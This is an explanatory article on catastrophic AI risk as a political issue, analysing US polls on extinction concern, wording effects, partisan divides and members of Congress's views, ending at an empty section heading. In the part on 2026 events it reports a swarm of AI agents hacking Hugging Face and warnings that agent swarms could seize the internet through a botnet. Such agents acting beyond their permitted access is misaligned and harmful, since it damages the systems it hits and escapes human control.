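# Catastrophic AI risk as a political issue: public and elite opinion across countries

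## What political salience is and how it is measured

Political salience is the weight that voters or politicians give an issue relative to other issues. An issue can alarm most people in a country and still have low salience if they care more about prices or hospitals when they vote. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or human extinction. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about these outcomes for decades before politicians took much notice. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction, and governments began to respond.

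Much of the fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, could come well before superintelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about swarms of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction from a person. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

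A catastrophe might come from people using AI as a weapon or from AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans surveyed were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

### Awareness, worry, policy support and priority

Reports of public opinion on AI often do not distinguish between having heard of the risk, worrying about it, supporting a policy to address it, and ranking it above other issues.

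Pollsters seldom measure awareness directly. When the polling firm YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 how well they understood "the issues surrounding artificial intelligence", 14% answered a great deal, 41% a fair amount, and 40% not very much or not at all (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). These are self-ratings, and someone thinking only of deepfakes or job losses could truthfully claim to understand a fair amount.

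Surveys usually measure worry with a prompted question, which names AI risk and asks respondents to react to it. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Support for policy was higher, with 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026), written for the polling centre AP-NORC in the same season, reported that eight in ten adults wanted the US government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Despite the word "prioritise", this result measures policy support, because respondents did not have to give anything up in return.

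People can support a policy without worrying much about the issue it addresses. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. It also estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Together, these estimates imply that at least 42% of adults wanted the agency but worried little or not at all.

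Measuring salience requires a priority question, which makes respondents choose the few issues that matter most to them. AI does far worse on this kind of measure. Gizmodo reported that in the spring of 2026 pollsters ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other. Just before the November midterm elections, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI.

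### One poll that measured both

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered American voters both about human extinction from AI and about their political priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6% put AI among their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Therefore, about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, while about 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely.

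| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not think it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Therefore, about 93% (25 ÷ 27) of the voters who expected extinction did not rank AI. The magazine rounded its figures to whole percentages, so the true share could be anywhere from about 89% to 96%.

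In the table, about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). The 2% in the first calculation is a remainder that rounding could turn into 1% or 3%, so this small difference may not be real. Most of the voters who ranked AI apparently had other reasons, such as jobs or the data centres that companies want to build near their homes. A rise in the salience of AI therefore does not prove that catastrophe has become more salient.

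The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter limited to two choices could pick the cost of living and health care and still rank AI third. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs explained the result by saying that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters do not see the effects in their own lives. Timing may be part of this. When Rethink Priorities set a time limit in 2023, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50. A voter who thinks extinction is decades away has some reason to vote on current living costs instead. Many of the 27% may also never have considered the matter and answered only because they were asked. Rethink Priorities warned of such "pseudo-opinions" on a subject new to most respondents.

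If distance explains the low salience of AI, that salience could rise suddenly. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 did not show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans, and opinion collapsed after it. Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to cause a similar shift on AI. The comparison is loose, since abortion had divided the American parties for decades. Jain also said that anyone who "knows" the political implications of AI is lying. The poll also predates most of the events of summer 2026.

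### How the wording moves the answer

The number of people who "fear extinction from AI" depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The cleanest comparison comes from two YouGov surveys seven weeks apart, both of about 1,100 adult citizens from the same panel. In late June 2025, YouGov (2025) asked how concerned people were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 43% were very (16%) or somewhat (27%) concerned. In mid-August, YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid.

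| Pollster and date | Question put to Americans | Share naming AI or concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

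The 16% figure is higher than the 4% partly because respondents could choose three causes instead of one, and two years of news may also have contributed. Time cannot explain the larger gap between 4% and the 46% whom YouGov found very or somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, because YouGov polled the same country shortly before the Rethink Priorities survey. The two results are compatible, since a person may be concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is a more likely cause of extinction. Choosing from a list of causes also doesn't measure political salience, because respondents are comparing AI with asteroids and plagues rather than with issues voters weigh, such as taxes.

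Quinnipiac's 73% is partly due to the summer's news and probably also to the words "could potentially threaten", which are easier to agree with than "cause the end". In the same month, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

Rethink Priorities made the main criticism of the concern question in 2023. Respondents can take "how concerned are you" to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Because extinction would be so bad, someone who puts the chance at 1% may answer "very concerned", just like someone who puts it at 50%, and readers of the headline figure will overestimate how many people think extinction is likely. To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry and likelihood separately. Fewer than 10% of respondents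 said they worried a lot or more.

The question is still useful because a government deciding how much precaution to take has to combine probability and severity, as people do when they buy fire insurance. A stronger reason to use it is that repeating the same wording allows comparisons over time, even if the wording exaggerates concern, as long as it does so by about the same amount each time. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. Surveys using YouGov's wording showed a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and later a split between liberals and conservatives that did not exist in 2023.

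Even so, the concern question may be capturing a rather diffuse unease. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, close to the 43% who had been concerned about AI doing so the previous June. The question tracks changes in concern reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how many people expect to die.

Answers to policy questions also shift with wording, though less. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause on some AI research after telling respondents that technology leaders disagreed about it, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's versions of the question. Embarrassment might distort answers in either direction, since respondents may fear looking unhinged or naive. To test for this, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many others thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely.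 The average guess was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that some people hid their own fears, or that they misjudged what others believed.

### Measuring salience among those who govern

Elite opinion here means the views of people with direct influence on policy, such as legislators, ministers, officials and security professionals. There are too few of them for ordinary polling, so observers mostly infer their priorities from their public actions. Speeches are the most plentiful evidence and take the least effort to produce. Open letters show who publicly endorses a statement, but drafters usually keep the wording vague enough for many people to sign. A bill takes staff time and commits its sponsor to particular measures, but legislators introduce many bills that they do not expect to pass. Recorded votes are harder to take back, but they are rare, and a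 single vote may cover a package in which AI is one item. Confidential surveys of officials come closest to measuring private beliefs, if enough of the right people answer.

Polls of the public cannot show how seriously politicians take AI risk. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which most American voters thought the Trump administration and Congress took AI risk too lightly, but this is evidence only of what voters think.

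Politicians and company leaders can overstate their beliefs in public. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote 51 days before the midterms that legislators had suddenly realised they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. He also thought that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Politicians can also understate their beliefs when they fear ridicule or a quarrel with the party leader. Because outsiders cannot observe beliefs directly, the best available check is whether a person acts on the stated view at a personal loss, for instance by voting against the party or giving up money.

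### The events to which governments reacted

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked for salience, without giving a probability or proposing a law. That November, Britain convened governments at Bletchley Park to discuss the most capable models, known as frontier AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. AI Safety Newsletter reported that the call had more than 50,000 signatures.

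The danger became less theoretical in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an investigation of the hack in late August. Downes says the incident moved Amodei to write in September, and quotes the warning that a more capable swarm, no better aligned with what people want, "could have caused catastrophic damage". Meanwhile, American officials had begun to restrict new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

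On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international cooperation on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does AI research. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The request was narrower than many headlines suggested. The employees wanted mechanisms for a future slowdown and did not call for an immediate one, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the difficulty behind the letter, which was that the companies increasingly agreed a slowdown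 might become necessary but none could risk slowing down alone.

Six weeks later, the call was for a slowdown itself. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Leaders of three other AI developers backed him within nine hours, by Berkowitz's account. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because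 it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale is costly, which makes his statement easier to believe, although a company may have other reasons to delay one.

Amodei said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, or projects there would pull ahead. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, used the same rivalry to argue against slowing down at all. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules that a company shapes to suit itself) "or an election-season psyop". The Times of Israel reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns.

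## American public opinion from 2018 to 2026

Researchers first measured Americans' concerns about AI in detail in June 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 adults through YouGov. They published the results in January 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*.

Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" might one day exist, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Respondents then rated its long-run effect on humanity. Twelve percent chose the worst option, "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 22% expected a bad result on balance, while 26% expected a good one. In the same survey, conducted more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 82% agreed that AI and robots need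 careful management.

The 12% is only a rough baseline, and subtracting it from any percentage in the 2026 polls would be meaningless. A single answer option covered both permanent dictatorship and human extinction. The question also assumed that very capable machines would arrive, which later polls usually did not.

The Pew Research Center has tracked general unease about AI since 2021 by asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, when millions of people first tried ChatGPT and the heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of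 these two events. Unease then stayed level for two years, while AI models improved a great deal.

### The same question from 2023 to 2026

The longest series of polls on AI catastrophe began on 3 April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Of these, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question in the same poll had quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people's answers more fearful.

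YouGov tested this within days on another 1,000 citizens. This time it asked about a pause in AI research only after the extinction question, listed eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, and 46% were again concerned. The test matters for the later surveys because YouGov has asked the question in quite different questionnaires. In spring 2026, for example, it followed questions about deepfakes, weapons and conscious machines.

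YouGov (2023) asked the question again that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing trade publisher, reported the result from the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) published the March and June 2025 results, and YouGov (2026) published the spring 2026 result.

| Dates of survey | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
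| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points from April 2023 to the end of 2024 and then rose by nine. The surveys of about 1,000 people have margins of error of three to four points, so both movements are probably real, while the difference between 43% and 45% could be chance. The apparent trend therefore depends on the starting date, with a steep rise since late 2024 but almost no net change since April 2023. The share who were very concerned hardly moved, from 19% in the first survey to 18% three years later. The first surveys came just after the open letter, and publicity may have raised their results for a while, but the series cannot confirm this.

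Although the overall level of concern was stable, young adults became much less concerned and older adults more so. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By April 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. These shifts of 17 and 14 points are larger than the margin of error for each age group, which is perhaps seven or eight points in surveys of this size. In April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were much more concerned (63%) than people who never used them (37%), so getting used to chatbots may not explain the decline among young adults.

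People also worry less intensely about extinction than about other harms from AI. In the 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% for deepfakes, 57% for declining human oversight in decision-making, 45% for job replacement and 44% for the creation of harmful weapons. The oversight item comes closest to loss of control, but someone worried about a computer turning down mortgage applications could give the same answer, so it can't be used to measure fear of catastrophe.

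### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

YouGov's question mentions AI to respondents. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has used an open question since December 2022 to find out who thinks of AI unprompted. It asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. Anyone who writes AI or something similar counts as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" qualify, but "technology" does not.

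The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The Observatory recruited the participants, 300 adults living in the United States and fluent in English, through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research.

With 300 people, the margin of error is about five points on the 24% and four on the 15%. The rise from 7% to 24% is therefore too large to be chance, though the rise from 12% to 15% could be. Selection bias is a bigger problem than random error, because Prolific's participants chose to sign up for paid online tasks. They probably spend more time online than most Americans, and some of them rate chatbot answers for AI companies. If the mix of people on Prolific has changed since 2022, that may explain part of the trend.

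A comparison with YouGov suggests that Prolific's participants are unusual. People normally name a threat more often when they choose from a list. Yet only 16% picked AI from YouGov's list in August 2025 (YouGov 2025), while 24% named it without a list in the Observatory's latest survey. Changes in opinion between the two surveys may explain some of the gap.

The Observatory acknowledges that its method is rough and that some participants contradict themselves or do not take the questions seriously. It doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself, but it trusts the upward trend, partly because answers to a separate question asking for probabilities usually moved in the same direction.

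Readers on LessWrong, the web forum where the Observatory published the results, objected that the coding rule would count people as unaware if they knew the arguments on AI well but thought nuclear war, pandemics and climate change were more likely to kill everyone. The Observatory agreed in principle but thought the effect was small, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. YouGov's surveys give some reason to doubt that so few do. In April 2023, about two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and a similar share were concerned about world war doing so. The figures were 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. The open question therefore probably undercounts awareness, though it still measures whether people think of AI without being prompted.

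Another reader thought that if a quarter of the public listed AI unprompted, the work of raising awareness was nearly done. The Observatory disagreed because it considered majority support for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction still unlikely.

### The polls of September and October 2026

Several national polls followed Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September. The next day, the polling company Public First began an online survey of 2,064 adults for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The first two groups total 37%. In The Argument's poll a few months earlier, 27% had called extinction likely, but the two polls' answer scales differ too much to treat the difference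 as a rise.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, 73% were concerned about future AI threatening human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. But a small majority worried more about people misusing AI than about AI agents.

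Quinnipiac's 73% is far above YouGov's 45% from April. The gentler wording and the events of the summer explain part of the gap, and so does the handling of undecided people. In YouGov's survey 18% answered "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out YouGov's undecided people raises the concerned share to 54% (45 ÷ 83), so about a third of the 28-point gap may not reflect a difference in concern.

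Polls on the pace of AI seem to contradict each other because many people who would otherwise accept a pause choose a middle course when they can. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

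For the same reason, Politico's 48% isn't comparable with the 57% to 69% who supported a pause in polls from April 2023. YouGov asked then whether people supported or opposed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI, and only one of its wordings mentioned the possible benefits of AI research. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continuing for the sake of the benefits. The apparent fall in support may be due entirely to this difference in wording.

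Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reported an AP-NORC poll that asked about the pace of AI without proposing any measure. It found that 64% thought the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Eight in ten wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said it was extremely or very important that it promote innovation. Slightly fewer said so about competing with China, which is the reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

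A person can have several of these worries and still be most concerned about one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his work to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said that "people relate to that".

Americans also have little trust in the people now giving the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies. Even so, about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought the leaders who warned of human extinction truly believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The two results are compatible, because people who think executives are sincere about the danger may well see that as a reason not to trust them with it.

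Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before the September warnings. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. YouGov found in April that 75% wanted more regulation. Opinion was much less settled on federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. While 31% supported blocking the states from passing their own laws, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure.

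### Liberals and conservatives

Until recently, fear of AI did not follow party lines. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey from the summer of 2023 in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. By September 2026 there were signs that supporters of the two parties were moving toward different views. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

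The table compares these figures with other poll results broken down by politics. It includes two YouGov surveys whose political breakdowns have not yet been mentioned. One, from early 2026, asked about "a technology" without naming AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers the other, a poll for The Economist.

| Date | Belief or concern | Democrats | Republicans |
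|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| Summer 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| August 2025 | AI among the likeliest causes of extinction (up to three choices) | 12% | 18% |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% |
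| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

The August 2025 survey did not show that Republicans feared AI more than Democrats did, because respondents had only three choices and 56% of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. That left Democrats with less room to pick AI. The four-point gap in April 2026 could easily be due to chance, because it comes from only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans.

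The widest gaps between the parties, of about 25 points, are on how serious the risks are and how fast development is going. Both questions are closely related to whether the government should step in, an issue on which Trump has taken a side. But most Democrats and most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought it important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported a pause, the most drastic measure in these polls, so a Republican politician who wanted to slow AI down would find many Republican voters who agree.

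Two results from 2025 appear to contradict the idea that opinion on AI is sorting along political lines. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Travis M., writing for the research website Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

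The surveys' dates explain part of the contradiction. Pew did its survey in June 2025 and Travis M. collected data in October 2025, months before any of the wide gaps appeared. If liberals moved mainly in 2026, all three findings were accurate at the time. YouGov's figures for liberals are from 2023 and September 2026, so the change could have happened at any point in between, but the small gap between the parties in April 2026 suggests that much of it came after that.

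The polls also measured different things. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. A conservative who dislikes chatbots in schools and a liberal who expects AI to escape human control would both answer that they are more concerned. Travis M. covered 16 concerns, of which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, but not enough to change the overall result. Conservatives and liberals can agree on such a broad measure while increasingly disagreeing about extinction, which is only a small part of what people mean when they say AI concerns them.

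YouGov's September article also differed from Pew's in comparing liberals with conservatives rather than Democrats with Republicans. Many Democrats and some Republicans call themselves moderate, so a gap between liberals and conservatives is usually smaller when measured between the parties. Part of the jump from a four-point gap in April to a 17-point gap in September comes from this change in the groups compared.

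The evidence suggests that the parties have moved apart on AI since 2023 because liberals have become more alarmed, not because conservatives have become calmer. Liberals make up about a quarter of American adults in most surveys, so a 19-point rise among them would add almost five points to the national figure even if nobody else changed their mind.

### What moved opinion

The timing suggests that the recent rise was a response to the events of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and the heads of the largest companies then asked for a slowdown. However, when Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. Even if the summer's events frightened Americans, this stability is plausible, because the hacking of an AI company doesn't affect most people's working day.

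The effect of these warnings on public opinion is hard to measure. Public First began its interviews one day after Amodei's essay appeared, soon enough to capture a reaction, but there are no answers to the same question from a week earlier to show how large the reaction was.

Another possible cause is an elite cue, in which supporters adopt the view of a politician or public figure they trust. The Express Tribune reported that Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk. If he had persuaded conservatives, one would expect their concern to have fallen below its 2023 level, but it stayed flat. His dismissal may still have prevented a rise that the summer's events would otherwise have caused. Liberals may have become more worried partly because Trump was not. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to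 show Trump's statements to only some respondents and compare the two groups' answers.

It is unclear whether fear of losing one's own job explains the longer trend. Between July 2023 and June 2025, YouGov repeatedly found that 34% or 35% of workers were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay, and in April 2026 it found 36%. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell and rose again during that time. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) fits that pattern somewhat better. The share of employed people worried that AI would make their job obsolete fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026.

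Concern about extinction more closely matches the public's view of AI's effects on society. In YouGov's surveys, the share expecting negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43%. By April 2026 both had levelled off, at 46% and 45%. This fits Travis M.'s finding that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. People who develop a more negative view of AI may give more pessimistic answers to any question about it, including one on human extinction, but with so few surveys to compare, this is only a reasonable guess.

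A better understanding of what AI can do is a weaker explanation. In April 2026, 39% of Americans thought AI was worse than professionals at scientific research, and 26% thought it was better. Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter were worried because AI had become good at research, especially research on AI. Knowledge does seem to matter for some people. At the end of 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. But they were a small minority, and they rated their own knowledge.

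Nearly all of these polls survey different people each time. When the result changes, they cannot show whether many people changed their minds a little, a few changed them completely, or the sample was just different. Tracking the gap between liberals and conservatives is harder still, because the people who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not all the same people who did in 2023. Interviewing the same respondents again solves both problems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this in the summer of 2026, when 1,241 of the 1,320 adults it surveyed had also answered its questions in February and March. That survey ended on 19 July, eight weeks before Amodei asked for a slowdown, so only another round with the same people could show whom the September warnings persuaded.

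## The US Congress, the White House and the security establishment

Congress held its first widely watched hearing on advanced AI on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, quoted a sentence Altman wrote in 2015 that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal supposed that Altman had been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare", and Altman began his answer by talking about jobs.

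In July of that year Dario Amodei and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave the subcommittee more specific warnings, including about biological weapons. From September to December the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed meetings for senators, called AI Insight Forums. One was about "doomsday scenarios", and most of the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that emphasised promoting AI more than restraining it and recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-defence research.

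Talk of losing control of AI became more common in 2025. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements that American politicians from both parties made that summer. One politician called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another warned that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and they chose quotes that show politicians taking the threat seriously, so the collection is not evidence of how common such views are.

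### A count of all 535 members

For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong contributor used language models to assess the views of every member of Congress on AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the results to score the members on three scales. The first was how "AGI-pilled" they were, meaning how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The second was how far they saw AI as a risk to all of humanity and not just to the United States. The third ran from 0 for members who did not mention China to 100 for those who gave competition with China as their only reason for caring about AI. The project cost about $300 in total, and the contributor also plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

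Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members. The contributor judged that roughly 20 of the rest took AGI seriously, and saw no clear split between the parties. The published list has 21 names, about 4% of Congress. It also includes whether each member seemed worried about safety, sometimes with a qualification such as "somewhat" or "maybe". The following totals count the qualified cases as worried.

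| | Takes AGI seriously | Also worried about safety | Not clearly worried about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Bernie Sanders (independent) | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Republicans | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The parties are therefore about equally represented among members who expect very capable AI, but they tend to fear different things. Five of the ten Republicans were worried only about losing an AI race to China. One of them, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The four Republicans in the middle column include Josh Hawley of Missouri, who said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." The one Democrat in the last column, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, was also mostly concerned about China. In the scores for all members, Democrats also made up most of the group most worried about a risk to humanity.

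"Worried about safety" is a loose category that includes both Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who talks more about job losses and AI's spiritual effects, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who talks about technology with both civilian and military uses. The contributor also noted that three of the members most concerned about safety had technical training. Bill Foster programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. All three are Democrats, so it is unclear from these cases whether their training or their party matters more.

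Readers questioned the scoring because language models are unreliable at placing things on a numerical scale, and the contributor agreed that the scores were noisy. To reduce the noise, the program averaged GPT-4o's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each one. If the model gave equal probability to 30 and 90, the member got 60. A middling score can therefore reflect the model's uncertainty rather than a politician's moderate worry. The contributor checked many of the quotes and found very few errors, but no second model checked the whole set. Some of the 151 members without quotes may have made relevant statements that Claude did not find.

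The contributor also thought members at both political extremes might be more worried than moderates. One reader pointed out that this could be an illusion, because Congress has so few moderates that a plot of the few worried members would look empty in the middle even if moderates were just as worried.

More importantly, a reader who works in politics objected that some politicians who say they are worried vote against every bill on the subject, a problem that better scoring would not fix. The study also appears to date from around the start of 2026, before the hacking of Hugging Face and the companies' calls for a slowdown, so the number of members who take AGI seriously has probably grown.

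### The fight over state laws

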